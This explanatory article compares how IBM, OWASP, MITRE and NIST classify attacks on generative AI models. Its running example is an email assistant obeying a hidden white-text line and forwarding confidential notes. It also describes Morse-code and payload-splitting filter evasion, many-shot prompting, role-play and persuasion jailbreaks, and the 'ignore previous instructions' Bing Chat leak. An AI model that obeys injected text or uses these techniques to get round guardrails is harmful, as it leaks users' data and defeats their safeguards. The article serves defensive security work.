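# How industry risk frameworks classify attacks on generative AI models

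## What is attacked, and the properties by which attacks can be sorted

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or computer code in response to an input. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, predicts what is likely to come next in a given text. Companies build these models into search engines, email assistants and programming tools. People have found many ways to write inputs that make the models misbehave. An attacker may want a model to reveal private data, explain something its developer trained it to withhold, or take an action its user never asked for, such as sending an email.

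Companies, standards bodies and volunteer groups keep catalogues of attacks on generative AI models. IBM publishes one, the security non-profit OWASP another, and the American research organisation MITRE a third. Their entries have names like prompt injection, jailbreaking, direct instructions attack and specialized tokens attack. A single attack can fit several of these names, largely because the catalogues classify attacks by different properties.

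### How a model's input is put together

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) gives the example of a long word, "unbelievable", which might take three tokens. The model keeps no memory between exchanges, so the application has to send everything relevant each time.

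The model in an email assistant receives text from several sources. The system prompt holds the developer's instructions and usually comes first. The user's message follows, along with any earlier turns of the conversation. The application may add retrieved documents, such as emails that match the user's question. If the model can call other programs, like a calendar or a web browser, the input also includes their outputs.

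The application joins all of this into one sequence and inserts control tokens, which are reserved tokens that mark where each part begins and ends. According to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, Gemma models use them to indicate whose turn it is and to separate one turn from the next. Other developers use different markers, and a model works much worse with the wrong ones. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, warns that if an application leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. This can happen because the model generates a reply by continuing a sequence of tokens.

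### Why there is no firm barrier between instructions and data

Guardrails are safeguards against unwanted output or actions. One kind is safety training, which developers give a model after it has learned from a huge body of internet text. This training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Other guardrails are outside the model. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes filters that compare inputs with known attacks, limits on what the model may access, and rules requiring a person to approve its actions. The filters miss new attacks and sometimes block harmless text.

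Developers also train models to rank sources of instructions by authority. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise the ranking from several vendors' documents: the provider's rules come first, then the developer's prompt, then the user's message, while a web page or an email has no authority. A model should use the information in an email but ignore any instructions in it. But this is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's design enforces it.

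*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) formalizes the problem. Let *s* be the developer's trusted text and *u* the untrusted text, joined into one sequence *x* = *s*‖*u*. A function *E* turns each token into a list of numbers, and the model computes its next action from *E*(*x*₁), *E*(*x*₂) and so on. Each token also has a provenance, trusted or untrusted, but *E* does not encode it, so a token gets the same numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Later stages do not restore the difference. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that all tokens pass through the same attention mechanism, the computation by which each token draws on the others. Control tokens are part of the sequence, so they pass through it too. They give the model evidence about who wrote what, and training determines how much weight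 the model gives that evidence.

Role markers may influence models less than developers intend. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the classifiers on identical passages that differed only in their role markers, then tested them on a short conversation about gardening. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the markers labelled the whole conversation as the user's, so style affected the score more than the markers did. One gardening conversation is a small sample, but they found the same pattern in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers measured the least confusion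 about roles and 70% where they measured the most.

A similar flaw in databases allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never executes the field's contents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. He reasons that a model only predicts the next token, so training it to favour instructions, or marking some text as data, tries to impose a distinction that the model itself lacks. He accepts that both measures make attacks harder, but doubts that anyone will ever stop prompt injection completely.

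Some researchers still hope to build the distinction between instructions and data into models. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists candidates such as blocks of text that the model can read but never act on, and attention mechanisms that take into account where text came from. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* presents a training method that uses nested tags to separate the two. The survey describes the markers in use today as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

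### Five properties of an attack

Any text in the input can influence the model, so the number of possible attacks is enormous. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ distinct 50-token strings. Because nobody can list every attack, people sort them by their properties. Five properties, or axes, recur in the catalogues and the research.

The **goal** is what the attacker wants to happen. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes four goals for attacks on generative AI: disrupting the service for others, making the system produce wrong or manipulated results, obtaining restricted information, and getting around the owner's limits on how the system is used.

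**Delivery** is the route by which the text reaches the model. The attacker may type it into the chat (direct) or plant it in material the model will read (indirect), such as a web page, an email or a tool's output.

**Construction** is how the text is built, apart from what it asks for and how it reaches the model. For example, an attacker can write the same request as a bare command or as a plea from a desperate relative. Damianakis and Psounis identify six parts of the text that an attacker can change while keeping the request the same: the instruction itself, the apparent source, the legibility of the text, the reason to comply, the situation in which the model is supposed to be acting, and the form of the response.

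The **search method** is how the attacker found the text. Attackers write many texts by hand. They generate others with a second language model that drafts and revises candidates, or with an optimisation algorithm that swaps tokens one at a time and keeps whatever works best.

**Access** covers what the attacker can use or change and what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues list control over training data, the ability to send queries, control over resources such as documents that the model will read, and control over the model itself, for example when its developer has published the weights (the numbers that training produces). The attacker knows everything about the system in a white-box attack, little or nothing in a black-box attack, and something in between in a gray-box attack.

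### One email, changed one property at a time

Damianakis and Psounis use a running example in which an attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. Suppose the victim is Maria, whose assistant can search her mailbox and send mail for her. A stranger emails her about a conference. Below the signature, the stranger has added a line in white text on a white background that instructs the assistant to forward the notes of Maria's last meeting to an address the stranger controls. When Maria asks for a summary of her new mail, the application puts the whole email, including the hidden line, into the model's input.

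Each row of the table changes one property of this attack and leaves the other four alone.

| Property | Original attack | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain the meeting notes | Make the assistant give Maria a false meeting time |
| Delivery | Hidden line in an email | The same hidden line in a document attached to the email |
| Construction | A bare command | The same request, presented as an urgent errand for Maria's manager |
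| Search method | The stranger writes the line by hand | A second model drafts hundreds of lines, and the stranger picks this one |
| Access | The stranger can send Maria email and knows nothing about the model | The stranger also has a copy of the model's weights |

The email itself does not change in the last two rows. An analyst who has only the text cannot tell how the attacker found it or what the attacker knew, so sorting attacks by search method or access requires information from outside the text. Goal and construction are usually visible in the text.

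The properties are separable in principle, but in practice some tend to change together. If Maria typed the line into the chat herself, the delivery would change from indirect to direct, and the access would also change, because the attacker would now be someone who can query the assistant. An algorithm that computes which token to swap next typically needs the model's weights and often produces an unreadable string, so using one changes the search method, access and construction together. However, Vassilev and colleagues note that some attacks transfer, meaning that text found on one model also works on another. An attacker who lacks a closed model's weights can therefore run the algorithm on a freely available model and use the result against the closed one.

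Researchers also don't always agree on where one property ends and the next begins. The white lettering hides the line from Maria, but the model receives the same tokens as it would from black text, so Damianakis and Psounis count the lettering as delivery. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) divides an attack into seven components, making concealment a separate component from delivery. Either choice is workable, but two people who follow different rules will label the same email differently.

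### What counts as a success

Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. In Damianakis and Psounis's formal definition, a fixed yes-or-no test decides whether the model's response *R* achieves the attacker's objective *O* in violation of the rules the model was running under. Models generate text partly at random, so the same attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Experimenters therefore repeat the attack and count the successes to estimate the probability that the test returns yes.

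Whether an attack counts as successful depends on how success is defined. Suppose Maria's assistant drafts the email to the stranger and then asks her permission to send it. The attack failed if success means that the notes left the company, but it worked if success means that the model obeyed the hidden line. Ye and colleagues used a strict definition in one experiment, where an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. Ordinary injected commands succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on most of the models they tested, and in 26% on one.

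A success rate also means little unless the reader knows what was counted and how many tries the attacker had. In two public competitions whose entries Damianakis and Psounis collected, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their objective, yet Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers reached a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect safety scores. Both figures can be right. If each try succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures, which should raise their chance of success further.

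### Four kinds of scheme

The schemes that sort these attacks also differ in purpose, and people often compare them as if they were rival versions of one list.

A research taxonomy is a set of categories with stated rules for what belongs in each. Its users are mostly researchers, along with red teams, who attack systems to test them. Damianakis and Psounis want their taxonomy to expose gaps in testing. For example, if every email in a test set uses a bare command, testers learn little about emails that impersonate a manager. NIST's taxonomy has a broader audience, including people who deploy and govern AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues offer it as a common language for future standards, and following it is voluntary.

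MITRE's ATLAS is the main knowledge base of adversary behaviour for AI. MITRE (2023) describes it as a living collection of tactics and techniques, based on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to do at some stage, and a technique is a way of doing it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, also list mitigations among ATLAS's contents. Security analysts use ATLAS to assess threats, plan tests and report incidents. For an analyst tracing the theft of Maria's notes, the hidden line is one step in a longer operation, so the analyst benefits from different labels than a researcher does. McHugh, who writes partly for threat analysts, argues that labels should follow the attacker's intent, because a model can turn many different wordings into the same action. Damianakis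 and Psounis label attacks only by how they are constructed, regardless of the attacker's goal.

People who build software can use a list of vulnerabilities to decide which weaknesses to deal with first. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is such a list, although OWASP calls its entries risks. It is intended for developers, data scientists and security professionals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking has traditionally rested on expert judgment, but for the 2026 edition the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also checked that judgment against thousands of real incidents. Excessive Agency, which roughly means giving a model more power to act than is safe, ranked third. Based on that entry, Maria's developer could decide that the assistant should not be able to mail strangers without asking her.

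A list of risks is broader still, and many of its entries involve no attacker. IBM's AI Risk Atlas includes hallucination, in which a model produces false statements, alongside prompt-based attacks. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes an approval process that involves business owners, risk and compliance officers and ethics officers. For each planned use of AI, companies decide which of the listed risks apply and plan a response to those, such as a filter or human review. They can also record why the other risks don't apply. A compliance officer at Maria's company would want to know whether the assistant reads mail from outside, but may never need to know how the hidden line was worded.

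## IBM's AI Risk Atlas and its types of prompt attack

IBM publishes the AI Risk Atlas as a set of web pages, one for each risk. The Atlas builds on white papers by the company's AI Ethics Board. One of these, *Foundation models* (2024), divides the risks of large general-purpose models into risks known from earlier AI, known risks that these models amplify, and new risks that come from their ability to generate content. According to Bagehorn and colleagues, IBM wanted the Atlas to provide a shared vocabulary, draw attention to risks that nobody could yet measure well, and help companies decide which risks matter for a particular use.

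By July 2025 the Atlas contained 95 risks, divided into five groups by where they originate. The training data group (16 risks) includes biased and poisoned data. The inference group (18) covers the use of a finished model, including what people type into it. The output group (21) covers what the model produces, such as hallucinations and toxic text. The non-technical group (18) ranges from legal accountability to effects on jobs. Between March and July 2025, IBM added the agentic group (22), for systems that can act with some autonomy. Each group has subdivisions that IBM calls dimensions, such as fairness or privacy, and the same dimension can appear in several groups.

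Each entry has a short description, an explanation of why the risk is a concern, an example from the press if there is one, related risks in other catalogues, and a tag that marks the risk as traditional, amplified by generative AI or specific to it. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a guide to the software that accompanies the Atlas, prints some entries in machine-readable form, including the one for evasion attacks, in which an attacker slightly alters the input to make a trained model give a wrong answer. The fields in that entry include the group and dimension, the dates on which IBM created and last changed it (6 March 2024 and 22 October 2025), and matches in other catalogues. It has no fields for delivery, construction, search method or access, so a reader who wants to sort attacks by those properties has to work them out from a description of one or two sentences.

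### Separate headings for prompt attacks and jailbreaking

Twelve of the 18 inference risks concern robustness, and IBM divides them between two headings. Nine are under "Robustness: prompt attacks". They include *Direct instructions attack risk for AI*, where the attacker plainly tells the model to misbehave, and *Specialized tokens attack risk for AI*, where the prompt contains unusual tokens, often chosen by an algorithm. The other three, including *Jailbreaking risk for AI*, are under "Robustness: model behavior manipulation".

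The prompt attacks also include encoded interactions, context overload and social hacking, all explained below. IBM's *Indirect instructions attack risk for AI* covers instructions hidden in outside material such as a website. IBM's *Prompt priming risk for AI* covers prompts that supply a certain kind of information, such as personal data, to draw out similar information. Prompt injection also has its own entry. The ninth prompt attack is probably prompt leaking, in which an attacker extracts the system prompt. The atlas lists jailbreaking under model behavior manipulation, along with evasion attacks and probably extraction attacks, which copy a model by collecting its answers.

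Most of the prompt attack entries describe what the attacker writes, but jailbreaking and evasion are defined by what the attacker is trying to do to the model. An attack can therefore belong under two headings, as IBM's jailbreaking example does. The jailbreaking page cites a study from Carnegie Mellon University and two other research centres, in which researchers got past guardrails by adding a short string to their requests. IBM's researchers elsewhere cite the same study as their source for specialized tokens. The specialized tokens page has no example, so a reader who looks only there will not learn about the best-known case.

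This arrangement dates from 2025. An older, undated version of IBM's jailbreaking page listed the attack under "Risks associated with input" and defined it as an attempt to break through the model's guardrails. In February 2025, the online index of the Atlas that Bagehorn and colleagues describe grouped prompt injection, prompt leaking, extraction and evasion under a single robustness heading for inference. That month, IBM still labelled prompt priming "multi-category". By 27 May, the specialized tokens page carried the new "prompt attacks" label.

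The June 2025 jailbreaking page adds that the attacker wants the model "to perform restricted actions". Both versions of the definition include attempts, so a failed attack is still a jailbreaking attack. IBM also removed the example's success rates, which were 99% on the open model Vicuna and up to 84% on ChatGPT. Bagehorn and colleagues acknowledge that new categories burden companies that have already sorted their systems under old ones. A company that adopted IBM's headings in 2024 would have had this problem a year later.

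### The types come from an earlier IBM paper

IBM's researchers had published most of these types the year before. In *Attack Atlas*, Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) proposed five types of prompt attack, plus a sixth label, mixed technique, for prompts that combine several. Twelve of the 13 authors worked at IBM Research, and three of them (Rawat, Daly and Varshney) also co-wrote the Risk Atlas paper.

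The Risk Atlas almost certainly took its types from *Attack Atlas*. The definition in IBM's *Context overload attack risk for AI* is identical to the one in *Attack Atlas*, and the definition in IBM's *Encoded interactions attack risk for AI* differs from the *Attack Atlas* version mainly in replacing "the application" with "the model". IBM's software also includes a taxonomy called "ibm-attack-risk-atlas", which IBM's *Risk to ARES Evaluation* uses to label prompts.

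The paper gives more detail than the Risk Atlas, because it divides several types into sub-types.

| Type in *Attack Atlas* | Sub-types | Entry in the Risk Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | None | Direct instructions, with indirect instructions as a separate entry |
| Encoded interactions | Split text, required output formats, misspellings, nested tasks, obfuscation, ciphers, rare languages and slang | Encoded interactions |
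| Context overload | Many examples, repeated tokens, irrelevant distraction | Context overload |
| Social hacking | Invented conversations, historical settings, role-play, leading responses, imaginary scenarios, detailed instructions, persuasion | Social hacking |
| Specialized tokens | None | Specialized tokens |
| Mixed technique | None | Apparently none |

Rawat and colleagues wrote for red teams and for blue teams, the defenders who respond to them. They considered earlier schemes too broad, too narrow or too detailed to be useful in practice. They also thought academic work concentrated on elaborate attacks, while companies mostly face simple ones that need few resources.

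Their stated rule is to sort a prompt by its form and meaning, regardless of who or what wrote it and what harm it might cause. They consider only attacks that take a single message. In the terms of the previous section, they sort by construction. One exception is the definition of specialized tokens, which mentions that an algorithm often designs them, a matter of search method. The Risk Atlas adds another by separating direct from indirect instructions, which differ in delivery.

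### Encoded interactions

In an encoded interaction, the attacker writes a request in a form that the model can process but its guardrails may not detect. The attacker might use a cipher, an uncommon dialect or a word puzzle, or split the request into pieces.

Suppose Maria's company is planning a merger under the code name Heron, and a filter blocks any message to the email assistant that contains the name. An employee who shouldn't know about the merger writes "Heron" in Morse code and asks the assistant to decode the word and find related mail. The filter finds no match and lets the message through. The model can decode the name because its training data included plenty of Morse code, and it then searches for related mail. The employee could also supply the name in two halves and ask the assistant to join them, which Rawat and colleagues call payload splitting. Both attacks work because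 the filter checks the message before the model decodes or joins the text.

A model's own safety training can fail here too, for a different reason. The model is trained on an enormous range of text, but developers can train it to refuse requests in only a small part of that range. It can therefore understand inputs that its safety training did not cover, possibly including requests in Morse code. Rawat and colleagues cite Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), whose *Jailbroken* calls this problem mismatched generalization.

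Rare languages work in a similar way, but only if the model can interpret the request and has had too little safety training in that language to refuse reliably. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing which languages the model handles. Rawat and colleagues expect the set of low-resource languages, those with too little training data, to change as models are trained on more languages. The same sentence might then count as an encoded attack on one model and an ordinary request to the next.

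Encoded interactions also include instructions about the format or style of the answer. An attacker may ask for the reply as a computer script, a data file or a particular literary style, so that a harmful request looks like a routine formatting task. The type also covers misspellings and slang, so it ranges from a stray space in a word to a full cipher. Defenders can narrow this range by restricting what users may enter. Rawat and colleagues note that an application that accepts only short English sentences may not need to prepare for ciphers or overloaded contexts. An email assistant cannot impose such a limit, because people write emails of any length and in any language.

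### Context overload and many-shot prompting

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. In a context overload attack, the attacker fills much of the window with material that makes the model more likely to comply.

The main variant is many-shot prompting, which *Attack Atlas* calls N-shot. The attacker writes *N* invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, then adds the real question at the end. After so many examples, the model is likely to continue the pattern and answer that question too. This tendency is also useful, because it lets users teach a model a new task with a few examples. In an attack, the examples counteract safety training, which makes refusals more likely.

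*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) uses published results from the benchmark DecodingTrust, which tested whether a 2023 version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses that appeared earlier in its input. Without any examples of a model giving out an address, GPT-4 revealed none. It revealed addresses in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three. An average of the three figures would hide how quickly the model's refusals declined, so Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade a system by its worst result.

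These figures come from one old model and one kind of data, so they are weak evidence of how current models would do. Three examples hardly amount to "excessive tokens", the phrase in IBM's definition of context overload, yet they had the effect sought with many-shot prompting. At least in this test, the pattern of the examples seems to have mattered more than their volume. An analyst could just as well classify the test as prompt priming, since the examples drew out personal data by showing the model similar data. IBM sets no minimum length for context overload that would settle which category applies.

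The other variants do rely on padding. In one, the attacker repeats a token or phrase many times before the harmful request. In another, the attacker surrounds the request with irrelevant material, such as a description of an object, to distract from it. Rawat and colleagues define both in a single line and don't explain why repetition weakens a model.

Long prompts can also get past a guardrail filter that reads less text than the model it protects, because an attacker can put the harmful part beyond the filter's limit. Rawat and colleagues recommend that filters handle at least as much text as the model does, if necessary by checking a long prompt in overlapping pieces. Checking in pieces should work well against padding, since the harmful request has to appear in one of the pieces. It may work less well against many-shot prompts, which rely on many examples building up across the whole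 text.

### Social hacking and persuasion

IBM's *Social hacking attack risk for AI* defines social hacking as the use of social engineering, such as role-play or hypothetical scenarios, to persuade the model to produce harmful content. In security, social engineering means manipulating people into giving up information or access.

In role-play, the attacker asks the model to speak as a character who would answer the forbidden question. Related prompts set the request in a historical period or an imaginary world without rules. Developers train models to follow instructions, and requests for fiction are normal. A harmful request inside a story puts instruction-following in conflict with safety training, a problem Wei and colleagues call "competing objectives." The model may treat the request as a writing task and produce text that is just as usable outside the story.

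In a leading response attack, the attacker asks the model to begin its reply with a few words of agreement. The model generates each word based on the text before it, so once it has written those words, it is less likely to refuse.

Persuasion gives the model reasons to comply, without needing fiction or a special format. Rawat and colleagues take this sub-type from *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which lists 40 techniques from research on how people influence one another. They include appeals to authority, flattery, time pressure and false promises. The email in the previous section that posed as an urgent errand for Maria's manager combined authority with time pressure. A model usually can't check such a claim. Persuasion may also work because models learned from text written by people, who are more likely to help when given a good reason.

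Honest users also do all of these things, which makes attacks harder to identify. Novelists ask for villains, nurses ask about overdoses, and many people do have an impatient manager. Rawat and colleagues warn that a guardrail that reacts to everything resembling an attack, including harmless role-play, will refuse too many legitimate requests. They also think elaborate role-play is often easier to detect than other attacks, because it tends to be long and has distinctive language and formatting. By that reasoning, a short, polite appeal to authority should be harder to detect than a page-long role-play about a chatbot with no rules.

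### Where the types overlap

Rawat and colleagues acknowledge that their types overlap. They note that specialized tokens could be considered a form of encoding, and that a very long role-play or a deeply nested task begins to resemble context overload.

Other overlaps are more awkward because they involve common attacks. One sub-type of social hacking is an invented conversation inside the prompt, in which a model agrees to provide harmful content. Many-shot prompting, a sub-type of context overload, consists of invented examples of a model complying. A prompt with two such exchanges looks like social hacking and one with two hundred looks like context overload, but no rule sets the number at which the classification changes.

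Prompts that tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions are even harder to classify. *Attack Atlas* classifies them as social hacking, as a kind of imaginary scenario. But many of them are blunt orders with no scenario, which fit the definition of direct instructions at least as well. In *Risk to ARES Evaluation*, a notebook from November 2025, IBM asked a language model which risks applied to one such prompt, which ordered a model to drop its safety rules and explain how to make explosives. The language model returned both social hacking and direct instructions. The press example in IBM's *Prompt injection* involves a similar order. A user told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its previous instructions, and the chatbot revealed its system prompt. That incident could fall under prompt injection, direct instructions, social hacking or prompt leaking.

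Overlap between types does little harm if a company uses the list as a checklist, since a risk that appears twice is unlikely to be forgotten, but it does more harm if the company counts attacks by type. Two analysts could follow IBM's definitions, label the Bing Chat incident differently and report different trends. *Attack Atlas* partly addresses this problem with its mixed technique label, but that label is meant for prompts that combine several methods. The order to Bing Chat used only one method, which fits the definitions of several types.

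### Whether the types help defenders

Rawat and colleagues argue that the types are useful because different attacks call for different defences, and they offer two kinds of evidence. First, they measured how similar the prompts in public datasets are to one another and found that combining datasets by attack type produced more uniform groups. But they assigned none of their 19 datasets to encoded interactions or context overload, so the comparison supports at most three of the five types.

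They also tested several guardrails on up to 200 prompts from each dataset. The table gives the share of attack prompts caught by two of them, Meta's moderation model Llama Guard 2 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety.

| Attack type | Dataset | Llama Guard 2 | Azure AI Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | Harmful behaviours | 98% | 1% |
| Direct instructions | Do Not Answer | 44% | 0% |
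| Social hacking | Jailbreak prompts | 3% | 79% |
| Social hacking | Ignore-instructions | 26% | 87% |
| Social hacking | SAP | 81% | 1% |
| Social hacking | TAP | 78% | 2% |
| Specialized tokens | GCG | 84% | 0% |

The results support the claim that no single guardrail is enough. A company that tested Llama Guard 2 only on plain harmful requests would have thought it nearly perfect and missed its 3% score on jailbreak prompts. The guardrails tested date from 2024, and their successors may perform quite differently.

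The evidence for the types themselves is weaker. Within social hacking alone, Llama Guard 2 caught between 3% and 81% of the prompts, and Azure's service between 1% and 87%, so knowing that a prompt is social hacking would not have helped a defender choose between the two products. The prompts' origin fits the results better. People wrote the jailbreak and ignore-instructions prompts, which Azure's service mostly caught, while language models generated most of SAP and TAP, where Llama Guard 2 did better. With four datasets this could be a coincidence, or the sets may differ in how openly they state the harmful request. Still, origin separates the results in *Attack Atlas* more cleanly than type does, although the paper deliberately leaves origin out of its scheme.

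A fifth detector, a small language model that Rawat and colleagues trained on most of these datasets, caught at least 82% of the prompts in every social hacking set. Its training data included similar prompts, which gave it an advantage. It also wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless prompts in a set designed to look suspicious, compared with 2% or less in sets of ordinary requests.

### The argument over grouping risks by stage

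Galdon Clavell and colleagues, of the auditing firm Eticas, make a separate criticism of the Risk Atlas's top-level groups. They classify the Atlas as organised by lifecycle stage, meaning the point in a system's development or use at which a risk arises, whereas regulators generally organise their rules by the kind of harm. A company that has sorted its risks by stage must therefore sort them again to show that it complies with the law.

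The Atlas's nine privacy risks, for example, are spread across four groups: three under training data, three under inference, one under output and two under agentic. A compliance officer preparing for a data protection review has to collect them from all four. IBM's dimensions make this easier, since all nine risks have the label "privacy". The dimensions help less with attacks, because the theft of Maria's meeting notes and a prompt that produces racist jokes may both appear as prompt attacks under robustness, although only the theft is a breach of confidentiality.

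Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticize most taxonomies for mixing risks with mechanisms, the ways a risk comes about. They list the leak of sensitive information as a risk, with the ways it can happen beneath it. By that standard, toxic output is a risk and social hacking is one way to cause it, but the Risk Atlas lists both as risks. A company that adds up its risks from the Atlas may therefore count the same harm more than once.

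Eticas has a competing taxonomy to promote, although IBM has included it in its software. Eticas's comparison of that taxonomy with 18 other frameworks also suggests that the problem is manageable. The Risk Atlas was the only framework with a close or exact match in all eight of Eticas's public categories. A category counted as matched if it had one matching entry, so this is evidence that the Atlas has broad coverage, but not that translating between the two taxonomies is easy.

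There is also a good case for grouping risks by stage, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues accept part of it, agreeing that the grouping suits the way developers work. Maria's company probably bought its model from someone else, so it cannot clean the training data, but it can filter the assistant's inputs, check its outputs and restrict what it may send. Grouping by stage keeps the risks each team can act on close together and lets an auditor see which can be tested before launch and which need monitoring afterwards. Eticas's own taxonomy uses the kind of harm for its main headings and tags each risk with its stage.

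## OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the security vendors' lists

IBM lists role-play, ciphers, overlong prompts and several other text-based attacks on models separately. OWASP covers nearly all of them in one entry because it classifies weaknesses in applications, and an email assistant that obeys strangers has the same weakness however they word their orders. MITRE's ATLAS divides an attack into steps, but it doesn't distinguish much between wordings either. Several security companies have published more detailed lists to fill that gap.

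### How OWASP ranks weaknesses

OWASP has published three editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, dated 2023, 2025 and 2026. Each entry describes a weakness, illustrates it with attack scenarios and suggests ways to prevent it or limit the damage. An entry's identifier combines its rank with the year, so LLM01:2026 is the top entry of the 2026 edition. A test report that mentions only "LLM06" is ambiguous, because LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption, which covers runaway use of a model's computing resources, in 2026.

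OWASP's 2026 list ranks prompt injection first, according to the security trade publication SC Media, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, and unbounded consumption. The last four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (lists of numbers that applications use to search text), and improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it). Since 2023, excessive agency has risen from eighth to third, and improper output handling has fallen from second to tenth. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* links these changes to advice from the project's leaders, who tell developers to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks.

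The theft of Maria's meeting notes involves at least three of OWASP's ten entries. Her assistant obeyed a line in a stranger's email (prompt injection), it could send mail to strangers without asking her (excessive agency), and confidential notes left the company (sensitive information disclosure). A single attack can therefore fall under several entries. This suits a developer, who can fix each weakness separately, but makes the list a poor tool for counting attacks.

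Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions, a placement that still rests mainly on expert judgment. Infosecurity Magazine reports relatively few recorded incidents. According to Invicti, a company that sells security testing software, OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect," meaning that incidents are rare partly because companies work hard to prevent them. This may well be true, but incident counts would also be low if the risk were small or if victims seldom noticed the attacks. Counts of attempts would be better evidence. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, which shows that people plant them but not how often they work.

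### How the prompt injection entry changed

The 2023 edition of OWASP's list defined prompt injection as an attacker manipulating the model through crafted input. It distinguished direct from indirect injection and also called the direct kind "jailbreaking". The 2025 edition dropped the attacker and counted any prompt that changed the model's behaviour in unintended ways. One of its scenarios is an accident, in which an employer hides an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by asking a chatbot to improve a CV.

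The 2025 edition also made jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection, according to a record hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The record lists direct, indirect and multimodal injection as the routes. Multimodal injection hides instructions in non-text content such as images. The entry's other scenarios included a payload split into pieces, a string of meaningless characters added to a prompt, and instructions in several languages or in code. IBM would put these under encoded interactions and specialized tokens, but OWASP used them only as illustrations and gave them no identifiers of their own.

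The August 2026 edition describes an injection by three properties: the surface that delivers it, how it propagates, and how the attacker encodes it. For Maria's assistant, the surface is an email and the encoding is plain English in white letters. The injection doesn't propagate, because it acts once and leaves nothing behind. It would propagate if the hidden line contained an instruction to copy it into every message the assistant sent, or to save it as one of Maria's preferences. Invicti notes that text saved in an assistant's memory affects every later session that reads it, so deleting the original email would not end the attack.

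Surface and encoding correspond roughly to delivery and construction, but the five properties that most schemes use do not include propagation, which is what the text does after the model has followed it. In 2023, most injections ended with the conversation. OWASP probably added propagation because assistants now retain information and write to files and databases that other models read.

OWASP maintains a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released on 9 December 2025, for systems that plan and act with some independence. Its first entry is Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker redirects the agent's goal. The other nine cover tool misuse, abuse of an agent's identity and permissions, compromised components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, failures that spread from one agent to others, misplaced human trust in agents, and rogue agents.

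The two lists overlap most in their top entries. The hidden line in Maria's email is a prompt injection because of how it influences the assistant, and a goal hijack because of what the assistant does next. Agent Goal Hijack excludes some prompt injections, such as one that makes a chatbot insult a customer, because the chatbot has no longer-term goal to hijack. It also covers attacks that prompt injection does not, in which an attacker redirects an agent with false information that contains no instructions.

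### Tactics, techniques and case studies in ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of conventional cyberattacks. In its July 2026 data, MITRE (2026) lists 16 ATLAS tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different stages. Fourteen of them have counterparts in ATT&CK, such as Initial Access, Persistence and Exfiltration (getting data out). The other two are AI Model Access, which means gaining some ability to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which means preparing an attack against a particular model.

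Each tactic has techniques under it, and some techniques have sub-techniques. A sub-technique's number adds a suffix to its parent's, so prompt injection is AML.T0051 and its indirect form is AML.T0051.001. One technique can fall under several tactics. Entries also carry a label for the kind of system they affect: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI, or an organisation's ordinary computer systems.

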